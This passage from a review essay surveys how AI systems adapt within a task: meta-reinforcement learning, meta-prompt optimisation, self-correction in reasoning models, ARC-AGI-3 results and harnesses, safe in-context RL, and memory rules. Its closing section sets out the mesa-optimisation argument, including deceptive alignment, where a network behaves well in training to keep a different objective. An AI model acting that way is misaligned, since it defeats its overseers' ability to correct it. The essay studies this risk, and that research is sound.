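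This time LaMer did worse than ordinary RL on Sokoban (68.8 against 71.9 per cent) and Webshop (70.3 against 79.7), slightly better on ALFWorld, and much better at Tic-Tac-Toe. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test tasks. The Sokoban gap would then be four tasks, which could easily be chance, and the Webshop gap would be twelve. The Webshop result reverses one of Jiang and colleagues' main results. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, but the reversal is still a good reason not to treat LaMer's lead as settled.

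MAGE also changes the reward. Instead of paying for success in every episode, it pays for the improvement on the previous one. If $R_n$ is the reward in episode $n$, the total over three episodes is

$$(R_1 - 0) + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3.$$

Without discounting, only the last attempt counts, so the model can use the first two to gather information without penalty. On Webshop, MAGE solved 66.4 per cent of tasks on the first attempt and all of them by the fifth.

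Yang and colleagues also trained a version in which each episode's reward credited only the actions in that episode, though the model could still see its earlier attempts. Even without credit for success in later episodes, the model improved over repeated attempts, but it ended with lower scores than MAGE. Because the rest of the training was the same, the lower scores are good evidence that this credit helps.

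### Training the instructions instead of the weights

A language model can improve across attempts while its weights stay fixed. In *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash attempts a task several times, and after each attempt GPT-5 reads the record and rewrites Gemini's instructions. META-TTL optimises only the meta-prompt, the written instructions that GPT-5 follows for these rewrites.

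Meta-TTL runs a full series of attempts on a training task. A language model then studies the record and proposes a new meta-prompt, which Meta-TTL keeps if it improves results on a set of validation tasks. Training therefore changes only the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do.

Lou and colleagues score a series of $K$ attempts by

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,J_k}{J_{\max}\sum_{k=1}^{K} k},$$

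where $J_k$ is the reward on attempt $k$ and $J_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. In a series of six, the last attempt counts six times as much as the first.

On three text adventure games used in training, the score rose from 0.215 with an unoptimised meta-prompt to 0.396 with the optimised one. On three new games, it rose from 0.286 to 0.414. The models were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the meta-prompt. The gap between the two conditions widened over the six attempts, as expected if the meta-prompt improves learning. Compared with the new games, the gain was smaller on unfamiliar websites (0.722 to 0.766) and larger on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company (0.433 to 0.583), a field absent from training.

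The optimised text is mostly general advice about learning. For example, if the first model repeats a mistake, the second should check whether the first ignored the advice or the advice was wrong. The second model should also record the conditions under which a finding held, and make only small changes when experimenting with a successful strategy. This advice doesn't depend on a particular game, which helps explain why it transfers.

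Lou and colleagues also compared their method with training the second model's weights by reinforcement learning, using the much smaller Qwen3-4B in that role. On new games, the untrained model scored 0.168, reinforcement learning raised this to 0.174, and Meta-TTL raised it to 0.232. Meta-TTL needed 350 practice runs, compared with 1,920 for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning barely improved on the untrained model, so it was a weak baseline here. After training, Meta-TTL with the original pair of models used 364,000 tokens over six attempts at a text game, compared with 196,000 without any adaptation.

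### Self-correction within one answer

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also improve within a single attempt. Its own text serves as memory, and later reasoning can correct earlier mistakes. The best-known example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the rewards covered only the accuracy and format of its output. During training, its answers became longer and more accurate, and it began to reconsider what it had already written, often after a word such as "wait". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

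DeepSeek did not explicitly reward self-correction, but rewarding correct answers encourages it, because a model that catches its mistakes will get more answers right. DeepSeek's later R1 model is weaker evidence of emergence. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the company first collected thousands of examples of more natural reasoning. R1 could have learned some of its self-correction by imitating them.

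DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1-Zero, also reconsidered its work before any reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that it did so in a fair number of its answers to 500 mathematics problems. R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often, but the answers in which it did were not necessarily more accurate.

The word "moment" may also be inaccurate. *Logic-RL* (2025) tracked another model through 1,800 steps of reinforcement learning and found that words such as "check" and "verify" became more common gradually.

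*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces where language models' use of the word "wait" comes from. Across 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models that almost never used the word, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the runs. After fine-tuning on written reasoning, 13 of 14 such models began using it.

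Reinforcement learning can still amplify the habit in a model that has it. OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, used "wait" 0.04 times per thousand tokens after its first stage of pretraining. A second stage, which included examples of reasoning, raised this to about 4, and one course of reinforcement learning later raised it to more than 12. The model's use of reconsidering words was then a better sign that a step was actually wrong, but the model also used them more readily.

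Counting words associated with self-correction is an imperfect measure of the behaviour, since a model could correct itself without using them. Reinforcement learning can also add something even when a model already has this vocabulary from pretraining. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), it raised the share of problems that models solved at least once in several tries by 10 to 30 percentage points. This share should have risen much less if training had only made the models favour answers they could already produce. Most likely, pretraining supplied the beginnings of self-correction in R1-Zero and outcome reward made it more frequent, while other models improved greatly without the familiar signs of it.

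### Rewarding progress during an answer

Outcome reward has a drawback for teaching self-correction: if the final answer is right, it reinforces every part of the reasoning equally, including detours that contributed nothing. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat a long answer as a trial and divide its reasoning into episodes, with a new one starting at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".

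To find out how much a segment has helped, they stop the model there and make it answer at once. Let $J_j$ be its chance of being right after segment $j$, and $J_j^*$ the chance under the best possible strategy with the same number of segments. The cumulative regret over $k$ segments is

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\left(J_j^* - J_j\right)\right].$$

Suppose the best strategy is always right. One answer has a 20 per cent chance of being right after its first segment, 90 per cent after the second and 100 per cent after each of the next three. Its regret is 0.8 + 0.1, or 0.9. Another answer stays at 20 per cent for four segments and reaches 100 per cent on the fifth, for a regret of 3.2. Outcome reward is the same for both answers because both end at 100 per cent.

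Qu and colleagues first applied this idea to a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from R1's answers. In answers of 6 to 10 segments, each segment brought the model closer to the right answer, but in answers of 41 to 45, further segments often didn't help and sometimes made things worse. Stopping early and taking the most common of several short answers gave better results for the same amount of computation. Harder problems tend to get longer answers, but that alone cannot explain why the majority vote did better on the same problems. Because the model imitated R1, the result is only indirect evidence about outcome reward.

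Training cannot minimise regret directly, because nobody knows the best strategy. Meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) instead adds a bonus for progress to the outcome reward:

$$r_j = J_j - J_{j-1}.$$

A segment that raises the chance of a right answer from 30 to 55 per cent gets a bonus of 0.25, and one that makes no progress gets none. If these bonuses were added up over one answer, they would equal the final chance minus the initial one, which gives the model little more information than the outcome does. The MRT objective therefore scores each segment separately, starting from text that an earlier version of the model wrote.

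The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, for two models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| Outcome reward | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| MRT | 55.9 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe MRT's gain as two to three times that of outcome reward, but MRT is ahead by only about one percentage point. Both models had already learned from reinforcement learning or from another model's reasoning, so they had less left to gain. The saving in tokens is more impressive, since MRT used them 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficiently as outcome reward.

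Both methods had the same limit on answer length in these tests, but MRT uses more compute in training because it samples extra answers to estimate progress. Qu and colleagues expect MRT to still perform better if both methods get the same total compute for training and use, but they leave that test to future work.

### Rewarding longer answers

A simpler way to encourage a model to try more ideas is to reward it for writing more. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, do this only when the model gets the answer wrong. An answer of length $L$ then receives

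$$R_{\text{len}} = -\eta\,(L_{\text{target}} - L)$$

if it is shorter than the target, and no penalty otherwise. The target is the length of the original model's answer to that problem plus a fixed increment. With the default $\eta$ of 0.3/9,000, a wrong answer that falls 3,000 tokens short loses 0.1. A correct answer loses nothing for being brief.

Models can earn a length reward by repeating themselves. When Wang and colleagues used the length reward alone, accuracy rose but the text became more repetitive, so they added a penalty for using the same ten-token sequence too often. With both terms, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 53.8 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, against 49.4 with outcome reward alone. The paper's table shows a smaller gain on three tests of general reasoning, from 66.1 to 67.6.

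The new model writes longer answers, so the comparison does not control for the amount of computation at inference. Wang and colleagues partly address this by forcing the baseline to continue past its usual length. The baseline's accuracy levelled off or fell, while the new model's kept rising. Extra tokens alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although a model may use extra length poorly if it was never trained to write answers that long.

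They also report more backtracking (a count of 121 instead of 103), but another language model did the counting. Kou and colleagues found that automated judges like this can reverse the trend that human readers see, so the higher count is weak evidence of more self-correction.

Length does not seem to matter most. MRT made answers slightly shorter and more accurate, whereas a plain penalty on length in the same experiments reduced DeepScaleR's average from 54.5 to 50.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues measure exploration by counting distinct ten-token sequences, which has a similar limit because a model can raise the count by rewording one idea many times.

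## Adaptation in deployed models: results on ARC-AGI-3

The companies that sell the most capable language models disclose little about how they train them, so outsiders cannot compare training methods in these models as Jiang and colleagues did in a small one. Outsiders can still measure how well the finished models adapt. One demanding test is *ARC-AGI-3*, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (2026). It consists of 135 simple video games, each with its own rules that the player has to discover.

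### The games and the scoring

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The prompt at launch told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and how to reply, but not what the controls did or what counted as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

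An ARC-AGI-3 game resembles a trial in meta-RL because a player that remembers what it discovered on one level can use it on the next. But the episodes of an RL² trial repeat the same task, whereas each level of a game is a new and usually harder problem.

The score for a completed level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is roughly the median among people who completed the level on first seeing it. A cap limits the credit for beating people. A model that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent, and the test stops any model that uses more than five times as many. Only actions in the game count, so thinking between them is free.

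Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7 per cent.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for a level leaves out everyone who failed it, so a score of 100 per cent is above the human average. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

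### From under 1 per cent to 100

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games. It now uses two harnesses, defined in its *Official Testing Policy*. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a company built for its own models, such as keeping their private reasoning between requests and summarising long conversations.

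The table gives scores on the unpublished games, in per cent.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

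Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from ARC Prize's report of 4 December, as Faisal (2026) describes it in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.7 for Fable 5.2 without naming a harness, but that score presumably comes from the adapter, since the model scored 81.2 on the standard harness.

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it slightly on the adapter.

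Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months, so most of the improvement remains when the harness is the same.

The early standard-harness scores are not fully comparable because the default prompt changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and announced a new default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. Models tested in March were not given this instruction.

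### Taking away a model's reasoning

OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low score because the same model had finished long commercial games such as Pokémon FireRed. Its researchers found that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes in context, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

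OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one that retains the model's reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old context instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

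The weights were the same in both runs, so the difference comes from what Sol could retain. OpenAI gives a figure only for the two changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3 with Opus 5's 30.2, but Opus 5 earned its score on the unpublished games. Sol's own scores on the two sets of games differed under the official harness (13.3 and 7.8), so the comparison does not establish which model was better.

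Clearing an RL² agent's hidden state in the middle of a trial would have a similar effect, except that the agent would lose everything it had learned about the task. Sol still had a record of its recent moves but had lost its interpretation of them, which it could partly rebuild by thinking longer before each action. OpenAI observed this extra thinking, and it largely disappeared when Sol could see its earlier reasoning.

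Training also prepared the two agents for different situations. Every training trial of RL² begins with a cleared state, so an agent that loses its state is in a familiar situation and can start exploring again. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and summarises conversations that grow too long. A long list of moves without the reasoning behind them is probably unlike most of what Sol saw in training. The unfamiliar format, rather than missing information, may therefore explain some of its poor play. Researchers could test this by replacing the deleted reasoning with a short, accurate list of what Sol had discovered so far. If its score recovered fully, missing information would be the better explanation.

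Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, fit the idea that thinking can partly replace memory:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score on the standard harness but hardly changes it with the adapter. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

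Retained private reasoning explains the bottom row less well. With effort set to none, Astra should have little or no such reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. That gain more likely came from better handling of the game's history. Astra also did twice as well on the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness can carry forward.

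### Harnesses that supply part of the strategy

Some harnesses do more than retain a model's reasoning, which by itself gives the model no hints about the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Schema scored 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the higher score counted, so the total is somewhat inflated. NVIDIA (2026) raised Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent with its own agent system, AVO.

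These results show that a model with fixed weights can play much better than its results with the standard harness suggest. But Schema supplies a method for learning a game, which an agent such as AdA had to acquire in training, so the adaptation comes from the model and the harness together.

A harness can also help with some games and not others. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another game. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that a company offers to all its users. The Provider Adapter follows this distinction.

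### What the models learn during a game

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, but these scores do not show what the models understood. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* therefore reviews 160 replays. The researchers used AI agents to compare each model's reasoning with a written solution and checked the findings by hand.

The models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth had seen another key apply paint. But it never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to reproduce a pattern in the corner.

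The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. Earlier experiments suggest that a learner would fail in this way if it recognised known tasks instead of learning new ones.

Success could also mislead the models. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level happened to be easy enough to win anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept acting on the same theory and never recovered.

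Astra's notes are much better. In a game called s5i5, where mechanisms turn and change length, one note includes "rotate=(49,18)", which links an operation to the cell that performs it. Another lists the next changes in order: extend one mechanism to length 3, retract a second to 2, then shorten the first to 1. In a game where the player moves and carries things, a note gives the turn and the player's coordinates, and records that the player is facing west with empty hands.

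The player's position can change with every move, but the effect of clicking a cell is a lasting fact about the game. The prompt does not describe this effect, so Astra had to discover it by playing. Astra then combined such facts into plans, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do with its container and paint.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what it saw. It stored much of what it had learned in files outside its context.

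With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even once the models could finish the games. The low action count is good evidence that Astra did not rely on blind trial and error within a game, though it may have considered and rejected many theories in its reasoning, which uses no actions.

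*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) argues that neither efficient play nor sensible written reasoning establishes that a model changed its mind because of the evidence. It recommends changing the evidence and checking whether the model's decisions change to match. Astra's notes would suit this test. If a researcher swapped the coordinates of two controls in a note, a model that relied on the note should click the wrong cell, see an unexpected result and correct the entry. A model that worked everything out again each turn would be unaffected.

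### Possible sources of the improvement

Better pretraining could explain part of the improvement, because a model with broader knowledge and more capacity can generate more ideas to try in an unfamiliar game. Size seems to matter, since ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4 per cent and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8 per cent. But companies also train their small models differently, so this gap is weak evidence about pretraining.

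GPT-6 probably improved on GPT-5.6 most in exploring, remembering or planning. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, suggest this because its puzzles require a model to infer a rule from a few worked examples. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on them in July, so it could evidently infer rules from examples it was given, even though it did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it had to produce the examples itself. GPT-6 scored 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in September. This small rise may understate the improvement in inference, since GPT-5.6 had left little room for a higher score.

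Reinforcement learning in many interactive environments would be a natural way to improve those skills. If a company rewards a model for completing long tasks while keeping its memory, what the model learns early can help it earn reward later, as in the trial-based training of smaller language models. Adaptation would then be a goal of the training, or at least implied by its objective. OpenAI's account of its training is consistent with this, since the model keeps its reasoning across a long series of actions. But *GPT-6 Astra* credits only "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and does not describe the tasks or the rewards.

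A company could also train on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3. The test games are private, so a model can't memorise them, but a developer can study the 25 public games and generate thousands more in the same format. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle made of numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt never mentioned it. This is strong evidence that the older puzzles were in its training data. There is no comparable evidence about Astra and ARC-AGI-3.

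Targeting the benchmark directly can produce high scores. ARC Prize also runs an open competition on a separate set of private games, in which entries must run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56 per cent, which is higher than Astra's score on the standard harness, though the games were different.

The adaptation would still be real if a model had practised on similar games, since AdA also practised in a single simulated world and still had to discover the rules of each new game. But such practice would affect how far the ability is likely to extend. A model trained heavily on small grid games might fail on some other kinds of problem, as AdA did on one that was almost absent from its training.

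All three explanations predict efficient play, useful notes and high scores on the private games, and a company may well have used all three methods. Their predictions differ for tasks unlike the benchmark, where a model trained mainly on games similar to the benchmark's should lose much of its advantage. But outsiders cannot choose such tasks with confidence, because only the companies know what else their models were trained on.

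## Predicting and controlling adaptation

A developer knows a model's training data and objective, and can use them to predict how it will adapt. The features to look for in them depend on how the model acquired the ability to adapt.

| | Trained-for | Distilled | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What predicts its appearance | Reward that counts later episodes, memory that reaches them, and tasks with something useful to discover | Records of a learner improving, and a context that spans several episodes | Data in which context helps prediction. If memorised answers work equally well, the data's statistics and the stage of training matter too |
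| How far it generalises | Well to similar new tasks, but it can learn assumptions that fail elsewhere | It tends to take on the copied learner's assumptions. Results on very different tasks are mixed | It varies by skill, and reaches further when training tasks are many and varied |
| Whether it survives more training | It should, while the reward still depends on it | It should, while the records still show improvement | It can fade if memory does the job, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it |
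| Which test reveals it | Repeated attempts at new tasks, with memory kept and cleared | The same test, with the original learner for comparison | Changed labels or rewards in the prompt |
| Which lever changes it | Number of episodes, discount, cost limits | Choice of learner and records | Mix of training data, and what the model sees at use |

There is the least evidence on the effects of further training. In-context learning faded in networks that could memorise the answers instead. Training on an objective that still rewards adaptation should not remove it for this reason, but only long training runs could confirm this. A deployed language model may also belong in all three columns, if its makers pretrained it on text, trained it to imitate written reasoning and then rewarded it for completing long tasks.

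### Changing the objective

Longer training trials kept AdA improving for more attempts, and the discount between episodes determines how much early reward is worth giving up for information. Neither setting limits the harm an agent does while it explores. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a limit with a method called SCARED. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward after each action, and training aims for

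$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right]\le\delta\ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $G(\tau_k)$ is the reward collected in episode $k$, $G_c(\tau_k)$ is the cost of that episode, and $\delta$ is the safety budget. The limit applies to each episode separately. If it applied only to the trial's total, an agent could do a lot of damage in the first episode, when it knows least, and make up for it by playing safely later.

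During training, SCARED subtracts a penalty from the total reward:

$$\lambda\sum_{k}\max\bigl(0,\ \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)]-\delta\bigr).$$

The method raises $\lambda$ as long as the worst episode is over budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and three episodes have costs of 8, 4 and 3. Only the first exceeds the budget, by 3, so the penalty is $3\lambda$. Without the cut-off at zero, the other two episodes would contribute −1 and −2, cancelling the penalty. The agent also sees how much of its budget remains and trains with many different budgets, so a user can make it more or less cautious by changing the budget, without retraining.

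One test added 25 invisible obstacles to the dark room from the Algorithm Distillation experiments, and the agent incurred a cost of 1 each time it stepped on one. Goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in the test. Over repeated episodes, SCARED collected more reward and hit fewer obstacles. With a larger cost budget, it took more risks and collected more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget.

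Moeini and colleagues also trained a distilled agent on histories of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. In the dark room, it improved more slowly and by a smaller amount. In a version with a simulated robot, its reward rose but its costs did not fall. When it controlled a simulated four-legged robot at unfamiliar target speeds, its costs rose and its reward fell. It also responded inconsistently to changes in the budget.

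The result is surprising because the same researchers, reviewing earlier work, write that most meta-RL agents generalise little, since they match each new task to a similar one from training. They credit Algorithm Distillation with generalising much further. In their own experiments, the agent trained on reward adapted better to the shifted tasks, so the training method alone doesn't determine how far adaptation generalises. The shift was also less extreme than it may sound, since goals and obstacles near the edges were rare in training but possible.

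SCARED's limit leaves safety gaps. It applies to the average cost, so a single episode can exceed it, and it covers only harms that the developer has turned into a cost signal. Training enforces the limit only on the training tasks. The good results near the edges are encouraging, but they do not guarantee that the limit will hold on other unfamiliar tasks.

### Changing the training data

Fine-tuning a language model on one task often weakens its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. One possible remedy is in-context fine-tuning, which puts a few solved examples before each training question. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that this method's success depends on how the developer chooses those examples. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as translation and writing database queries.

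Models trained with randomly chosen examples learned to make little use of them. Their accuracy hardly rose when the prompt contained a close match to the question, and they then did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. Models trained with the most similar examples used close matches well but usually translated less accurately when the prompt contained none.

The training loss explains both failures. Random examples rarely help with the question, so using them lowers the loss only slightly, even though every prompt contains some. Using similar examples lowers the loss so much that it leaves less to reduce by storing the task in the model's weights.

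The most robust method trained models on contrasting prompts. Some had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had random examples plus one chosen for its similarity. In a fraction of the prompts, the researchers also replaced an example with a paraphrase of the question, followed by the correct answer. Models trained this way did well whether or not the prompt contained a close match.

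Malu and colleagues also tested for blind copying by shuffling the answers in a prompt so that every example had the wrong one. A model that looks for the most relevant example should give the answer now attached to that example, while one that copies blindly may give any of the others. Training on similar examples produced more blind copying than the contrast method did. But the comparison at high similarity gives the contrast method an advantage, because some test prompts, like its training prompts, contained paraphrases with correct answers. Without paraphrases in training, the contrast method did worse on close matches.

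*Dual Process Learning* (Anand et al., 2024) describes an earlier approach, which periodically reset the weights in a model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. The model could not rely on what it had stored about particular words, so it had to keep using the structure of the context. When the researchers stopped the resets partway through training, the model could also use information stored in its weights. Contrasting examples have a similar aim but leave the weights to ordinary training.

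### Choosing what the model remembers

Developers can also change how a model adapts without retraining it, as the large effect of the harness on ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared rules for what a model should remember. They gave Qwen3.5-9B streams of related tasks, such as bugs in one code repository or faulty queries to one database. The model made 16 attempts at each new task and was scored only on these. It could then learn from them before moving on.

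The researchers put records of earlier attempts into the prompt. Two rules kept the best attempt from every round, even if it had failed, and the other two kept only successes. When the prompt ran out of space, the rules either dropped the oldest records or stopped adding new ones. The researchers also tested each rule with reinforcement learning that updated some of the weights during use, which goes beyond in-context adaptation. The table gives average success in per cent.

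| Records in the prompt | Weights fixed | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 37.0 |
| Best attempts, drop the oldest | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| Best attempts, stop when full | 43.5 | 49.8 |
| Successes only, drop the oldest | 47.9 | 50.3 |
| Successes only, stop when full | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Every memory rule, used with fixed weights, helped more than updating the weights without memory. No rule was best for every kind of task. Keeping only successes worked much better on tasks that used a suite of apps, but keeping failures as well worked slightly better in the code repository. On the database tasks, the rules that kept failures did no better than having no memory.

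Memory also made the model less careful. It looked up less documentation, which saved time when its records already contained the answer, but it also submitted more database queries without testing them first. In the last task of one stream, the model with memory ran no test queries in any of its 16 attempts, while the model without memory always ran at least one. Both failed every time, so testing would not necessarily have helped on that task, but across the database tasks memory increased wrong submissions as well as successes.

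Updating the weights restored much of the model's checking, and the model still saved time on familiar lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can refine how a model uses its records. A developer who cannot update the weights could still monitor how often the model checks its work, since checking can decline unnoticed while the success rate rises.

### The mesa-optimisation argument

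An agent could pass every test on its training tasks and still pursue a different goal on new ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines this risk and introduces the term mesa-optimiser. It defines an optimiser narrowly, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally.

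Training scores a network's outputs and does not directly set any internal objective it may have. An objective that produces good outputs on the training tasks can therefore score well even if it differs from the training objective on other tasks. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. If the doors are then blue and the maze contains other red objects, an agent that learned to seek red things will navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

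Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect training to produce networks that search. Suppose training can do $P$ units of optimisation, spread over $N$ kinds of task that each need a different policy. Teaching the network to do $x$ units of its own search during use takes up $f(x)$ units. Each kind of task then receives

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

units in total. If $f(x)=10x$, for example, each unit of search takes $10/N$ units of tuning away from every task and gives back 1. Search then pays only when there are more than ten kinds of task. The researchers call this a toy model. They add that memory favours search too, because a network can store intermediate results and build on them.

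Meta-RL combines varied tasks with memory, and the paper describes RL² and the similar agent of Wang and colleagues as apparently the closest existing work to producing mesa-optimisers. But the argument applies at least as well to language models, since their training text is far more varied than a set of mazes and their context serves as memory. It therefore gives little reason to think that deliberately trained adaptation is riskier than adaptation that emerges from predicting text.

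The paper's most serious scenario is deceptive alignment, in which a network with a different objective behaves well during training so that training will not change that objective. Such an objective has to extend beyond the next weight update. Hubinger and colleagues think tasks that require planning across episodes could encourage objectives like this. RL² rewards planning across episodes, but only within a trial, when the weights are fixed, so the reward gives the agent no direct reason to plan across weight updates.

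A mismatch between an agent's objective and its reward is easier to look for when the agent was deliberately trained to adapt, because the developer knows the reward and can test the agent on tasks where a coincidence from training no longer holds. RL² failed such a test when the better levers switched from odd to even numbers. A mistaken belief about which levers give more reward would explain this failure as well as a different objective would. In principle, an agent with a mistaken belief should change course once the rewards contradict it, but RL² saw its rewards on the reversed levers and still failed. Even this doesn't rule out a mistaken belief, because a very strong expectation can produce the same behavior as a different goal.

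A controlled experiment could show whether rewarding whole trials makes the problem more likely. Researchers could train copies of one network in the red-door mazes, some on whole trials and some on single episodes, and then change the colour of the doors. If the copies trained on whole trials went to red objects more often than the others, that would be evidence that rewarding whole trials increases the risk.

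A more basic reply to the argument is that adaptation need not involve search or a stored goal, as Demski's distinction between search and control implies. Hubinger and colleagues accept that behaviour alone cannot identify an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do so. They also say that they are assuming search is enough to produce a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

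This reply is right about what one can infer from adaptation, but it is only partly reassuring. RL² relied on the wrong levers whether or not it contained a search process, and an agent that controlled something important could do harm in the same way.

### Reward hacking during use

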